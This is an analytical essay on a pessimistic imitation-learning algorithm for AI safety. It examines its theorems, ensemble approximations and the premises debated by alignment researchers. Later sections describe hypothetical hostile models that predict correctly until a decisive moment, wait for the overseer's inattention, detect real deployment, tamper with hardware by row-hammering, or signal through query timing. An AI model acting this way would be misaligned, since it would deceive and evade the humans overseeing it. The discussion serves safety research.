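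Deep learning avoids this search by never comparing alternative models. Training adjusts one neural network step by step until it predicts well, so it produces no ranked list of runners-up. The discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* was partly about whether one could recover such a list. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed training a population of networks from different random starting points, or with added noise, and checking how well they agree. She also suggested measuring confidence with a neural network Gaussian process, a statistical model that very wide networks approximate. She acknowledged that neither method would come with a formal guarantee. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, doubted that ordinary training could yield anything like the top models of a posterior. He also pointed to evidence that networks from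 the same training process behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger.

Hubinger's second point seems to me more serious for safety, because similar networks can agree and all be wrong. In the three-model case, an ensemble with many copies of the 90% and 60% models and none of the 0% model would fail just as the imitator did when α was 0.2.

Ensembles are nevertheless the usual substitute for a posterior. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 imitation learner by Menda and colleagues that defers to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagrees enough. It proved more robust in environments that restart. In reinforcement learning, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) follows common practice: it weights a small number of trained networks equally and treats the result as the posterior. It then optimises the average over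 the networks instead of the worst case, so it uses neither the full list of models nor the minimum rule.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question how to approximate the pessimistic imitator tractably. They think using an ensemble of models may be progress, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant alternatives in the posterior. Cohen's thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), addresses the underlying need for faster ways to measure uncertainty. It develops a Gaussian process method whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, while the standard method's grows with the cube of that amount. The new method outperformed other fast methods on regression benchmarks, but regression is very different from modelling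 a person's behaviour over an unlimited history.

No tractable version of the whole algorithm seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest runnable relative comes from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their method takes a fixed set of generative models and either returns a response or abstains. In its strictest setting, with a single round, it draws a response from the plain average of the models and accepts it with probability

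(lowest probability any model gives the response) / (average probability).

The average cancels, so the method produces each response with exactly its minimum probability and abstains the rest of the time. For the 90% and 60% models, the average probability is 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b. Accepting a with probability 0.6/0.75 and b with probability 0.1/0.25 gives a probability of 0.6 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.3 for abstaining, as before. The method only has to sample from each model and compute the probability of a given response, so it can apply the minimum rule to whole texts or images without listing every possible one.

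But the method has no posterior weights and does not learn from a demonstrator, so in the strictest setting, one model that gives zero probability to every normal response can make it abstain forever. The pessimistic imitator would drop such a model after one query. Kalai and colleagues deal with the problem by averaging the s lowest probabilities instead of taking the lowest, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe.

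They tested this with s equal to 2 on three sources of images, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, their method returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. However, the test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same image model and so agreed completely.

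Separately trained language models may agree very little on long responses, even if all the models are harmless, and Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. The pessimistic imitator would have the same problem if it wrote word by word. If it had a 1% chance of querying at each word, it would finish fewer than 1% of 500-word replies without a query. Many of those queries would be about harmless differences in wording, since the minimum rule does not distinguish them from differences that matter.

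A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), includes a version of its algorithm in which, if no response has passed, a coin toss decides whether to abstain or return one of the rejected candidates. This reduces abstention and makes the system more useful, but a response can then be more probable than the minimum allows. An imitator that did the same would lose the inequality that limits each action's probability to (1 + the query probability) times its true probability.

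## What the theorems prove, and how strong they are

Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems about the pessimistic imitator, all of which assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list. Together, the theorems show that events that are unlikely under the demonstrator can stay unlikely under the imitator, even as it needs her help less and less. But the bound on these events is so weak that it excludes almost nothing at realistic numbers.

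Write θ for the query probability at a given step, A for the number of actions, and w for w(true), the prior weight of the true model. Four of the theorems use the same constant:

Q = A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

A small example, not in the paper, lets us check the theorems against exact numbers. It uses the earlier case of two equally weighted models, in which the travel agent says yes to vegetarian options with probability 1/3 under one and 2/3 under the other. Suppose 2/3 is correct, this is all she decides, her one client makes a request at every step, and α is 0.01.

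While both models are in the top set, the lowest probability that either assigns to each answer is 1/3. The imitator therefore says yes, says no, or queries with probability 1/3 each. Once seven more of her answers favour one model than the other, the odds are 128 to 1. The other model's weight is then 1/129, which is below 0.01, so the imitator drops it.

### Queries become rare

Theorem 1 limits the cubes of the query probabilities, summed over the imitator's whole unlimited life:

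expected value of Σ θ³ ≤ Q.

The sum of the cubed query probabilities can be finite only if the query probability θ shrinks towards zero. The total number of queries can still be infinite. For example, if θ were 1/√k at step k, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and would never stop querying.

Theorem 1 allows at most t^(2/3) × Q^(1/3) queries on average in t steps. The guaranteed query rate falls slowly, since halving it takes eight times as many steps, although Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that queries "rapidly diminish in frequency".

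The proof starts with an easier case, a learner that sees every choice the demonstrator makes.

1. Take the n models with the most weight and average their predictions by weight. The squared errors of this average, summed over all time, have an expected value of at most 6/w + 3.
2. The average of the top n models differs from the average of the top n − 1 only because of the nth model. If both averages are close to the truth, the nth model must be close too, unless its share of the average is tiny. The test for the top set ensures a share of at least α, and this step multiplies the error bound by a constant over α².
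3. The top set holds at most 1/α models, so adding up their errors costs another factor of 1/α.
4. If every model in the top set is close to the truth, so is the minimum over them. The probability missing from the minimums is θ, and the expected sum of θ² is therefore at most Q. The factor A in Q comes from combining the errors on different actions.
5. The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which it does with probability θ. Each θ² therefore counts only a fraction θ of the time, which turns the squares into cubes.

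In the two-model example, the imitator makes about 21 queries on average over about 62 steps, then stops querying because it has only one model left. The sum of the cubed query probabilities is about 62 × (1/3)³, or 2.3, while the upper bound in Theorem 1 is 120 million.

### The true model stays in the top set

A low query rate is worthless if the imitator has dropped the true model. Theorem 2 limits this risk:

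probability that the true model is in the top set at every step ≥ 1 − α/w.

Call this event E. It covers the imitator's whole life, however long.

The proof follows the quantity 1/(posterior weight of the true model), which never rises on average. In the two-model example, it starts at 2. If the demonstrator says yes, which has probability 2/3, the true model's weight rises to 2/3 and the quantity falls to 1.5. If she says no, the weight falls to 1/3 and the quantity rises to 3. The average is still (2/3 × 1.5) + (1/3 × 3) = 2.

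The quantity behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $2 and cannot go into debt has at most a 2 in 100 chance of ever reaching $100, since otherwise the game would be profitable on average. The quantity starts at 1/w, and the true model can leave the top set only if the quantity reaches 1/α, which has probability at most α/w.

For the two-model example, Theorem 2 gives a bound of 2%, and the exact chance is 1/129, or about 0.8%. Theorem 2 is therefore much tighter here than Theorem 1. Its argument is also easy to reuse. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a system that estimates the risk of harm from a proposed action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the correct theory of the world stays among those the system considers, provided α is below δ times that theory's prior weight.

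### Convergence, and the need for fairness

Theorem 3 compares the probability that the imitator picks an action by itself with the probability that the demonstrator picks it. Let d be the sum of the absolute differences over all actions at one step. Then, among runs in which E holds,

expected value of Σ d³ ≤ Q / (1 − α/w).

This follows almost directly from Theorem 1. As long as the true model is in the top set, each minimum is at most the true probability. The differences therefore all have the same sign and add up to the missing probability, so d equals θ. Dividing by 1 − α/w accounts for the fact that the runs in E may have more than their share of the querying.

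Theorems 4 and 5 concern what happens in the world, so they need a further premise called *fairness*. An environment is fair if its observations do not depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the actions. A demonstrator is fair if her choices do not depend on who chose the earlier actions, though they may depend in any way on what those actions were.

The theorems assume that the environment and the demonstrator are fair, meaning that neither behaves differently depending on whether the demonstrator or the program chose an action. A client who quits on learning that a program picks his restaurants makes the environment unfair, and a demonstrator who grows careless because the program handles most requests is unfair herself. Cohen and colleagues have little choice about this premise, because no imitator could make events unfold as they would under the demonstrator if the world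 treated identical actions differently. But the premise can hold only approximately in reality. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that a person taking an action and a program taking it are physically different events. A program's computations also have physical side effects, which the theorems do not cover.

With fairness, Theorem 4 bounds the KL divergence over the first t steps, given E:

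KL(I‖D) ≤ Q^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

This is the safer of the two directions. The proof shows that each step adds at most θ to the divergence, so the total is roughly limited by the expected number of queries. The bound divided by t goes to zero, but the bound itself keeps growing. Cohen said in the same discussion that no amount of data would bring it to zero. The bound counts everything from the first step, when the imitator knows nothing about the demonstrator.

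### Unlikely events stay unlikely

Theorem 5 is the main result. With D(B) and I(B) as before, it states that for any event B in the first t steps,

I(B and E) ≤ t²Q / [ln(t²Q / (27 D(B))) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²Q / D(B))^(1/3) / 3)]³.

The formula is easier to understand through the inequality from which Cohen and colleagues derive it:

I(B and E) ≤ D(B) × exp[(t²Q / I(B and E))^(1/3)].

The proof goes as follows.

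1. At a single step, while the true model is in the top set, the imitator takes each action with at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability, counting the times she takes it after a query.
2. Under fairness, the environment's factors cancel when one compares the two probabilities of a whole history. The history is therefore at most as many times more probable under the imitator as the product of all the factors 1 + θ, and this product is at most exp(Σ θ).
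3. Theorem 1 limits Σ θ. For a given sum of cubes, Σ θ is largest when θ is the same at every step, and this gives an average of at most t^(2/3) × Q^(1/3) over all runs.
4. But the proof needs the average over the runs in which B happens, and those may not be typical. If B and E happen together in one run in a thousand, nearly all the querying could be concentrated in those runs, where the sum of cubes could then average 1,000 × Q. In general it can average Q / I(B and E), so Σ θ can average t^(2/3) × (Q / I(B and E))^(1/3).
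5. Putting this average into the exponential gives the inequality above, which has I(B and E) on both sides. Solving it gives the explicit formula.

(The paper's summary of this proof gives the growth of Σ θ as t², but the derivation has t^(2/3). The t² in the final bound comes from cubing it.)

The bounded factor in step 1 of the proof applies to each of the imitator's steps separately. A bounded-factor guarantee would need a limit on the product of these factors over the imitator's whole life, and step 4 does not provide one. B may be an unusual event in which the demonstrator's answers leave it unclear which model is right, so that querying goes on much longer than usual. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not prove a nice bound on the ratio".

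What they get instead is *polylogarithmic*, meaning that it depends on a power of the logarithm of D(B). For extremely small D(B), the bound is roughly

t²Q / [ln(1/D(B))]³.

The bound goes to zero as D(B) does, but very slowly. If one event has probability 10⁻ⁿ under the demonstrator and another has probability 10⁻²ⁿ, the bound for the second is only about eight times lower. If the bound were a fixed multiple of D(B), it would be 10ⁿ times lower.

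Theorem 5 still improves on Theorem 4. A limit of K on KL(I‖D) alone implies that I(B) is at most about K / ln(1/D(B)). Apart from corrections for E, Theorem 5's bound is the cube of this fraction, which is smaller whenever the fraction is below 1.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough

A probability can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 excludes nothing. The inequality for Theorem 5 allows I(B and E) to equal 1 unless

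D(B) < exp[−(t²Q)^(1/3)].

Cohen and colleagues give no numerical example of this threshold, but their formulas are easy to apply. Take two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 for the true model, α at 0.01, and 100 steps. Then

Q = 2 × (240 + 12) × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁸,

and (t²Q)^(1/3) is about 17,100. The threshold is therefore e to the power −17,100, or about 10 to the power −7,400. An event that required a one-in-a-million choice at every one of the 100 steps would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ under the demonstrator. Theorem 5 would still allow it to be certain under the imitator.

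A much simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The query probability is at most 1, so the factor at each step is at most 2, and the product over 100 steps is at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This argument uses only the first two steps of the proof and does not need Theorem 1. For each argument, the table shows how improbable an event must be under the demonstrator to guarantee that its probability under the imitator stays below a given level, still counting only runs in E.

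| Limit wanted under the imitator | D(B) needed for Theorem 5 | D(B) needed with a factor of 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Anything below 1 | 10^(−7,400) | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1% | 10^(−34,600) | 8 × 10⁻³³ |
| One in a million | 10^(−744,600) | 8 × 10⁻³⁷ |

Theorem 4 has the same problem. With these numbers, it bounds the KL divergence by about 21,000, but a factor of 2 per step already keeps it below 70.

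Q is so large that Theorem 1 restricts nothing until about Q steps have passed, which takes 16 years at one step per second. Over 100 steps, for example, the sum of the cubed probabilities cannot exceed 100 anyway, so a limit of 500 million adds no information. Theorem 5 gives a tighter bound than the factor of 2 per step only after about 3Q steps, or 48 years. By then, both of these bounds require D(B) to be below about 10 to the power −456 million.

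Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the imitator more knowledge at the start by querying the demonstrator for the first N steps and treating the resulting posterior weights as the new prior weights. If this raised w from 0.1 to 0.9, α could rise to 0.09 without increasing α/w, and the threshold for 100 steps would improve to about 10⁻⁴⁴⁰. They add that the initial querying helps little if most of the models behave almost identically during those N steps. Even with the most favourable values of w and α, Q is at least 72 for two actions, so Theorem 5 cannot do better than the factor of 2 per step until after about 216 steps.

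### A weak proof or a weak algorithm

No client quit at the travel agency, so the imitator behaved far better there than the theorems guarantee. With 17 possible actions (the sixteen answers and doing nothing) and the settings of that experiment, Q is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual sum of cubes cannot have averaged much more than the average number of queries, about 487, because the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability. Over a full run, Theorem 5 excludes nothing unless an event's probability under the demonstrator starts with about 27 quintillion zeros after the decimal point.

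Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in the 2021 discussion how many queries it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, for a small ε. Cohen thought this approach could achieve such a bound but had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the gap was "a weakness of the proof technique, not a weakness of the algorithm".

Simple cases partly support him. One has ten equally weighted deterministic models and uses the table's values, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Each of the nine wrong models disagrees with the true one at a single step, and no two disagree with it at the same step. The imitator then queries exactly nine times and otherwise does what the demonstrator would. Every event has the same probability under both, but Theorem 5 rules out almost nothing.

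Christiano used a similar case to argue that the number of queries must sometimes grow in proportion to 1/w, and Cohen agreed. The proved bound is much worse, with Q growing at least as fast as 1/w⁴ because α must be below w. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible, and they call this "a ripe area for research".

The two-model example shows that the algorithm has a weakness of its own, however. Let B be the event that the first n answers are all no. The demonstrator says no with probability 1/3 each time, so D(B) is (1/3)ⁿ. While both models are in the top set, the imitator says no by itself with probability 1/3, and the demonstrator says no after a query with probability 1/3 × 1/3. If exactly k of the n answers came from queries, the probability is

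C(n, k) × (1/9)^k × (1/3)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k they were. The true model stays in the top set as long as k is 6 or less. Adding up these cases and dividing by D(B) gives a ratio of about 18 for n = 10 and about 2 million for n = 100. For large n it grows as the sixth power of n.

Therefore, no fixed factor c can hold for every event, even in runs where the true model never leaves the top set. Lowering α makes the imitator more cautious but increases the ratio, because both models stay in the top set for longer. The probabilities themselves remain tiny. A run of 100 noes has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ under the demonstrator, and about 4 × 10⁻⁴² under the imitator with the true model still in the top set. Cohen is probably right that someone could prove a far stronger theorem about this algorithm, but that theorem could not bound the ratio by a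 fixed factor for every event.

### When the true model drops out

Theorem 5 covers only the runs in which E holds. For the event B as a whole, the guarantee is

I(B) ≤ I(B and E) + α/w.

The last term is the kind of slip that a bounded-factor guarantee rules out, and it doesn't shrink when D(B) does. With w at 0.1 and α at 0.01, this term is 10%, so the theorems don't guarantee that the total probability of any event is below 10%.

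The slip is a real possibility, not just an artefact of the proof. In the two-model example, if the demonstrator's answers reach seven more noes than yeses before they reach seven more yeses than noes, the imitator drops the true model, keeps only the wrong one, and says no two thirds of the time from then on. This is the 1 in 129 chance from Theorem 2. The slip matters most for very rare events. Runs in which the imitator drops the true model give 100 noes in a row a probability of about 10⁻²¹, more than 10²⁰ times the probability from all other runs.

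Koen Holtman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, gave an example of what can go wrong when α is too large. It has 10¹⁰ equally weighted models and an α of 10⁻⁴, so the top set almost certainly leaves out the true model from the start. Here α/w is a million, so Theorem 2 guarantees nothing. If all the wrong models predict the same action at some moment, and that action kills the demonstrator, the imitator takes it without asking. Later queries get no response, so the imitator learns to do nothing, as if that had been the demonstrator's policy.

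Lowering α reduces the slip proportionally but weakens the bound on I(B and E), because Q grows as 1/α³. With w at 0.1, cutting the slip from 10% to one in a million means lowering α from 0.01 to 10⁻⁷. The threshold for 100 steps then falls from 10^(−7,400) to about 10^(−745 million). Developers must also choose α without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on how to estimate w.

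If an event is impossible under the demonstrator, the size of Q does not matter. The event cannot happen while the true model is in the top set, so the only risk is the slip, however long the imitator runs. At the travel agency, α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance that the imitator ever recommends a restaurant without a Michelin star to the client who always wants one is at most about one in 190 million. This is the strongest practical guarantee the theorems give, but it requires the true model to assign the event a probability of exactly zero.

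## The premises: a true model on the list, and few hostile ones

The theorems about the pessimistic imitator assume that one model on its list describes the demonstrator exactly, and their guarantees are useful only if α is below that model's prior weight. In 2021, Cohen answered questions from other alignment researchers under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and much of the discussion was about whether a real system could meet these conditions.

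### A model that is exactly right

*Realizability* is the assumption that the list contains a true model of the demonstrator, one that gives the right probability to every action after every possible history. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often infeasible, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person somewhere.

The earlier two-model example shows what can go wrong when the true model is not on the list. The imitator considers only the models that say yes with probability 1/3 and 2/3, with α at 0.01, but this time the demonstrator says yes half the time. Her answers favour neither model in the long run, so the lead of one over the other moves up or down by one at random with each answer. After 49 queries on average, the lead reaches seven and the imitator drops the model that is behind. With one model left, it never queries again. Half the time the remaining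 model is the 2/3 model, and the imitator will almost certainly say yes at least 600 times in its next 1,000 answers, which the demonstrator would do less than once in a billion tries.

A demonstrator can also do something that every model rules out. If the travel agent left even one queried request unanswered, the weights of all 531,441 models would fall to zero and the imitator would have no posterior.

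Cohen and colleagues think an imitator might still be safe if the best approximation on its list rarely produces the bad events, but they leave this to later research. The two-model example does not contradict them, because 600 yeses are nearly certain under the 2/3 model, which makes it a bad approximation for that event.

One response is to make the list enormous. Cohen argued that imitation has an advantage here over planning, because an agent that models the whole world has to model itself too, but an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, disagreed in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He argued that even a deterministic person with only 100 neurons, each with 10 meaningfully different settings, would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, and the list would need to include the right one.

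Demski also objected that the true model must stay in the top set even when other models predict better by chance. Theorem 2 addresses this, provided α is far enough below the true model's weight. But with 10¹⁰⁰ equally weighted models, α would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the top set would initially include every model on the list.

Kosoy hoped to do without an exact model. In her approach, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can allow a set of probability distributions instead of one. It describes what can be modeled with the available computing power and leaves the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that the probability of a yes is between 0.4 and 0.6 is true of a demonstrator who says yes half the time. Kosoy said she had some idea of how to apply this to imitation, but Christiano was fairly unsure that it would work.

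If the imitator applied the minimum rule to that range, it would say yes with probability 0.4, say no with probability 0.4, and query with probability 0.2. It would keep querying at that rate unless further data narrowed the range.

### The cost of a small prior weight

Even if the true model is on the list, its prior weight may be tiny. Christiano's example has N equally weighted deterministic models and N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. At each decision, one model's prediction differs from all the others, and each model is the exception exactly once. The majority correctly predicts the demonstrator's action except when the true model is the exception, in which case all the other models predict the same catastrophic action.

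The imitator cannot tell these cases apart, because in each one a single model disagrees with the rest. It has to query at every decision until the true model is the one that disagrees, which takes N queries at worst and about N/2 on average. The true model's weight is 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w(true). Christiano thought that the weight of a correct model of a person was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which would make the number of queries far too large to be practical.

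Cohen accepted the example but found it "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world, where most wrong models of a person are wrong about nearly everything. He guessed that if the first observation were a paragraph of his own comment, it would rule out at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one. As long as observations keep ruling out models at this rate, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(true). Raising a weight of 2 to the power −10¹⁴ to a reasonable size still takes about 10¹⁴ doublings, though one long answer can provide many of them.

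Christiano agreed that progress would be fast for a while. The theorems do not include the argument for this, and he thought someone should formalise it. Cohen suspected that formalising it might amount to stating the claim as a second assumption. Cohen was not convinced that the fast phase would ever end, but Christiano expected it to end if some of the wrong models were competent enough to predict the demonstrator correctly for as long as doing so served their goals.

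### Hostile models

Such models can exist because a list of all short programs includes some that simulate reasoning beings. Rohin Shah, another participant, gave the example of a program that simulates an alien civilisation. Its members realise they are in a simulation and predict the demonstrator correctly so the program keeps its weight. Eventually they make one false prediction that serves their own ends. Pre-training does not remove such a hostile model, because it is as accurate as the true one until that prediction.

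After pre-training, the important quantity is therefore the hostile models' weight relative to the true model's. Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this precise. Let ε be an upper bound on the hostile models' total prior weight and δ a lower bound on the true model's prior weight. For simplicity, she assumed two possible actions and deterministic models. The imitator discards every model with a weight below δ, then does the following at each step.

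1. It adds up the prior weights of the remaining models that predict each action.
2. If one action leads by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the other, it takes the leading action.
3. Otherwise it queries, and discards every model that predicted wrongly.

The hostile models have at most ε between them, so removing them would not eliminate a lead of more than ε. The imitator therefore acts only when it would have acted the same way without them, or when all the remaining models agree.

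The number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. At first, the algorithm queries only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times before the remaining weight is close to ε. From then on, each query eliminates at least one model with a weight of at least δ, which can happen about ε/δ times. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion, this comes to about 20 queries followed by about 1,000 more, whereas 1/δ is a billion. In Christiano's example the algorithm brings no improvement, because nearly all the weight is on hostile models and ε/δ is about N.

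Unlike the pessimistic imitator, this algorithm can overrule the true model. Kosoy had to assume that any action a weighted majority of the non-hostile models would take is safe, and she wanted a formal justification for that assumption. Elsewhere in the discussion, she noted that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless model.

Christiano agreed that the algorithm settles how many queries are needed for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators who act partly at random, he expected something like (ε/δ)², since a hostile model could then make small changes to the probabilities instead of one outright false prediction. His main worry was the size of ε/δ itself, which he thought had a significant probability of being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight, a hostile model reaches this ratio by being only 100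 bits shorter than the true one, a difference of one part in ten billion for models a trillion bits long. No demonstrator could answer 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) queries.

### Whether hostile models are shorter

Cohen expected the true model to be the shorter one. A hostile model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to mispredict it, so the part that computes what the demonstrator would do should be a simpler program by itself. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the whole, because the full description of a person may be very long, while a short program could generate that description and then run it. He added that if Cohen were right, the imitator could just use the shortest model that fits the data, without further protection. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was wrong.

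Demski knew of no way to prove that hostile models must be longer. People have goals and make plans, so an accurate model of a person already contains much of what a hostile model needs.

Hostile models may also need fewer bits for another reason. To predict a person from physics, a program needs the laws of nature and extra instructions for finding her choices in the simulated universe. Simulated beings who want to influence important decisions would look for the places where someone relies on such a predictor. A program that simulates them may therefore need fewer instructions to find the right place. Kosoy came to accept this and proposed a prior with a large fixed allowance for these instructions, so that using fewer would bring no advantage. Christiano found it "scary" to depend on writing down the right prior, because an attacker could exploit any remaining gap.

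### Whether they would attack together

The ratio ε/δ may overstate the number of queries, because hostile models that attack at the same moment together cause only one query. Cohen expected many of them to do so, since some moments offer far more influence than others. Spreading out the attacks would use up the demonstrator's time, but this would benefit other hostile models, not the one just exposed.

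Christiano replied that a moment when many hostile models would attack is a poor choice for them if it almost guarantees a query. If people will answer a billion queries and there are a billion competent hostile models, one of the models should manage to do at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity allows. He also noted that if a hostile model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ ways to pad it without making it longer than the true one. If the padding were meaningless, the copies would all attack together and a single query would rule them out, but the padding could also set the time of the attack, so that different copies attack at different times.

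Cohen answered that the imitator does not have to decide in advance which moments to guard. As long as the true model is in the top set, a false prediction at any time creates a disagreement, which makes a query likely. This seems right about harm, because a hostile model can then block actions but cannot make the imitator take an action that the true model rules out. It leaves open how many queries the demonstrator would have to answer. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ hostile models with different timings, she might have to answer queries indefinitely. People might then raise α to reduce the number of queries, which could push the true model out of the top set.

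### Setting α

Holtman's earlier example has 10¹⁰ equally weighted models and sets α to 10⁻⁴, which is so large that the true model is almost certainly outside the top set. Each wrong model contains a planner with its own goal. The demonstrator keeps a hammer ready to smash the machine if it misbehaves, so the wrong models all predict the expected action until she is distracted.

Holtman then worked out what happens if α is 10⁻¹¹. The last model in the ranking has 10⁻¹⁰ of the total weight, so it passes the test and the top set contains every model. When the others all predict the fatal action, the true model gives it probability zero. The imitator queries the demonstrator instead, and the answer eliminates all the models that were wrong.

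This safety requires the imitator to consider all 10¹⁰ models. A larger α would be safe only if the prior gave the true model much more weight than the hostile ones, and Holtman doubted that a preference for short programs would produce such a prior. Many goals take fewer bits to write down than the demonstrator's. Hubinger argued similarly that a hostile model can have almost any goal, because it behaves well during training regardless, while an honest model has to encode the right goal in full.

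### From a list of models to a trained network

Hubinger objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Shah explained that the assumption is about the training process, which uses Bayesian updating to select among models. Any of those models may be hostile, and the algorithm limits what a hostile one can do. Hubinger withdrew the objection and said he was much more excited about the research.

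He still doubted that gradient descent, the usual training method, could supply the many models that the minimum rule compares. Cohen thought that any generally intelligent predictor would have to consider many hypotheses. Hubinger replied that gradient descent need not consider them itself if it can find a network that does. The hypotheses would then be inside the network, where the imitator could not rank them or take a minimum over them.

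Kosoy regarded the lack of a good theory of deep learning as a separate problem, and suggested a way to train a network to query at the right times. Training would use artificial environments drawn at random from a distribution that favours simple ones, and would reward good predictions but not queries. A hostile network would learn little about the real world from this training, so it would be unable to time an attack. If a network performed well in n such environments, each run for as long as the intended use, the chance of a failure in use would be about 1/n.

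Hubinger doubted that any competitive system could remain unable to tell practice from real use. A network with access to real text could change its behavior only after seeing a sign that testers cannot fake, such as news that someone has factored a certain very large number. Kosoy answered that if the real environment came from the same distribution as the artificial ones, the network would have no way to tell them apart. Hubinger questioned whether this condition would ever actually hold. Their disagreement about neural networks had thus become partly a disagreement about realizability.

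### Whether ensembles err together

In practice, an ensemble of separately trained networks takes the place of the list. If each training run had an independent 10% chance of producing a good model, 44 runs would give a 99% chance of at least one. But Demski thought the outcomes are almost entirely correlated, so either nearly all the runs succeed or nearly all fail. If they were perfectly correlated, 44 runs would be no better than one. Vlad Mikulik, another participant, shared this worry because networks with the same design may have the same odd behaviour, though he would still trust an ensemble more than a single model. Cohen agreed that ensembles may have correlated errors, and said he claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

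Recent measurements on language models support the worry. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

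Changing only the random seed, as Kosoy suggested, may add little variety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained from the same base model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge raised the ensemble's effective size by only 0.11. These judges shared their earlier training, so networks trained separately from the start might differ more.

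But Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found that networks made very similar predictions even when trained from different random starting points. Compared with a single network, their ensembles of five typically raised the probability given to the correct answer in classification by less than 1%, whereas earlier studies of image recognition had found gains of about 20%. Their results are specific to networks that process graphs.

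Some evidence also favours ensembles. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) divides the uncertainty that more data could remove into a part due to randomness in training and a part due to which examples are in the data. An ensemble captures the part due to training, which was the larger one in the paper's experiments. For an imitator, however, the part due to the choice of examples may matter more, because if the data contain no example of how the demonstrator handles a dangerous situation, retraining on the same data will not supply one.

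Mixing different kinds of models does little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and 5% when their errors overlap as much as possible. With one way of reading the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

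The minimum rule needs only one good model, however, so it can do better than a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. An imitator that acted only when all 15 agreed would have erred on at most 1.6% of the questions, though it would have made many queries. That error rate is low for a law exam but far too high for disasters that the demonstrator would almost never cause.

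Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces much of the shared pattern in its data to a preference for certain answer letters, which would not matter in tasks without lettered options. But all these studies concern ordinary mistakes, and hostile models set to act on the same opportunity could agree perfectly until it arose and then fail together.

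### Side effects, queries and harm to the demonstrator

The theorems about events also assume fairness, meaning that the world responds the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose an action. But running a model is a physical event. Demski gives the example of row-hammering, in which a program accesses the same memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells change their values. A hostile model might use this to tamper with the computer it runs on. Giving the model a low weight would not prevent this, because the imitator has to run the model to update that weight.

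The best defence Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting them. Cohen accepted that his approach does not deal with such attacks.

Queries have side effects too. In the formal setting, the demonstrator's answer arrives within the same step, but a real person needs time to respond. Demski considered this the most serious problem with the approach. A hostile model in the top set can cause a query by disagreeing with the others, and it could do so just when a self-driving car needs to swerve. It could also use the timing of queries to send signals to the outside world. Christiano raised the possibility that many such systems would stop to ask at once.

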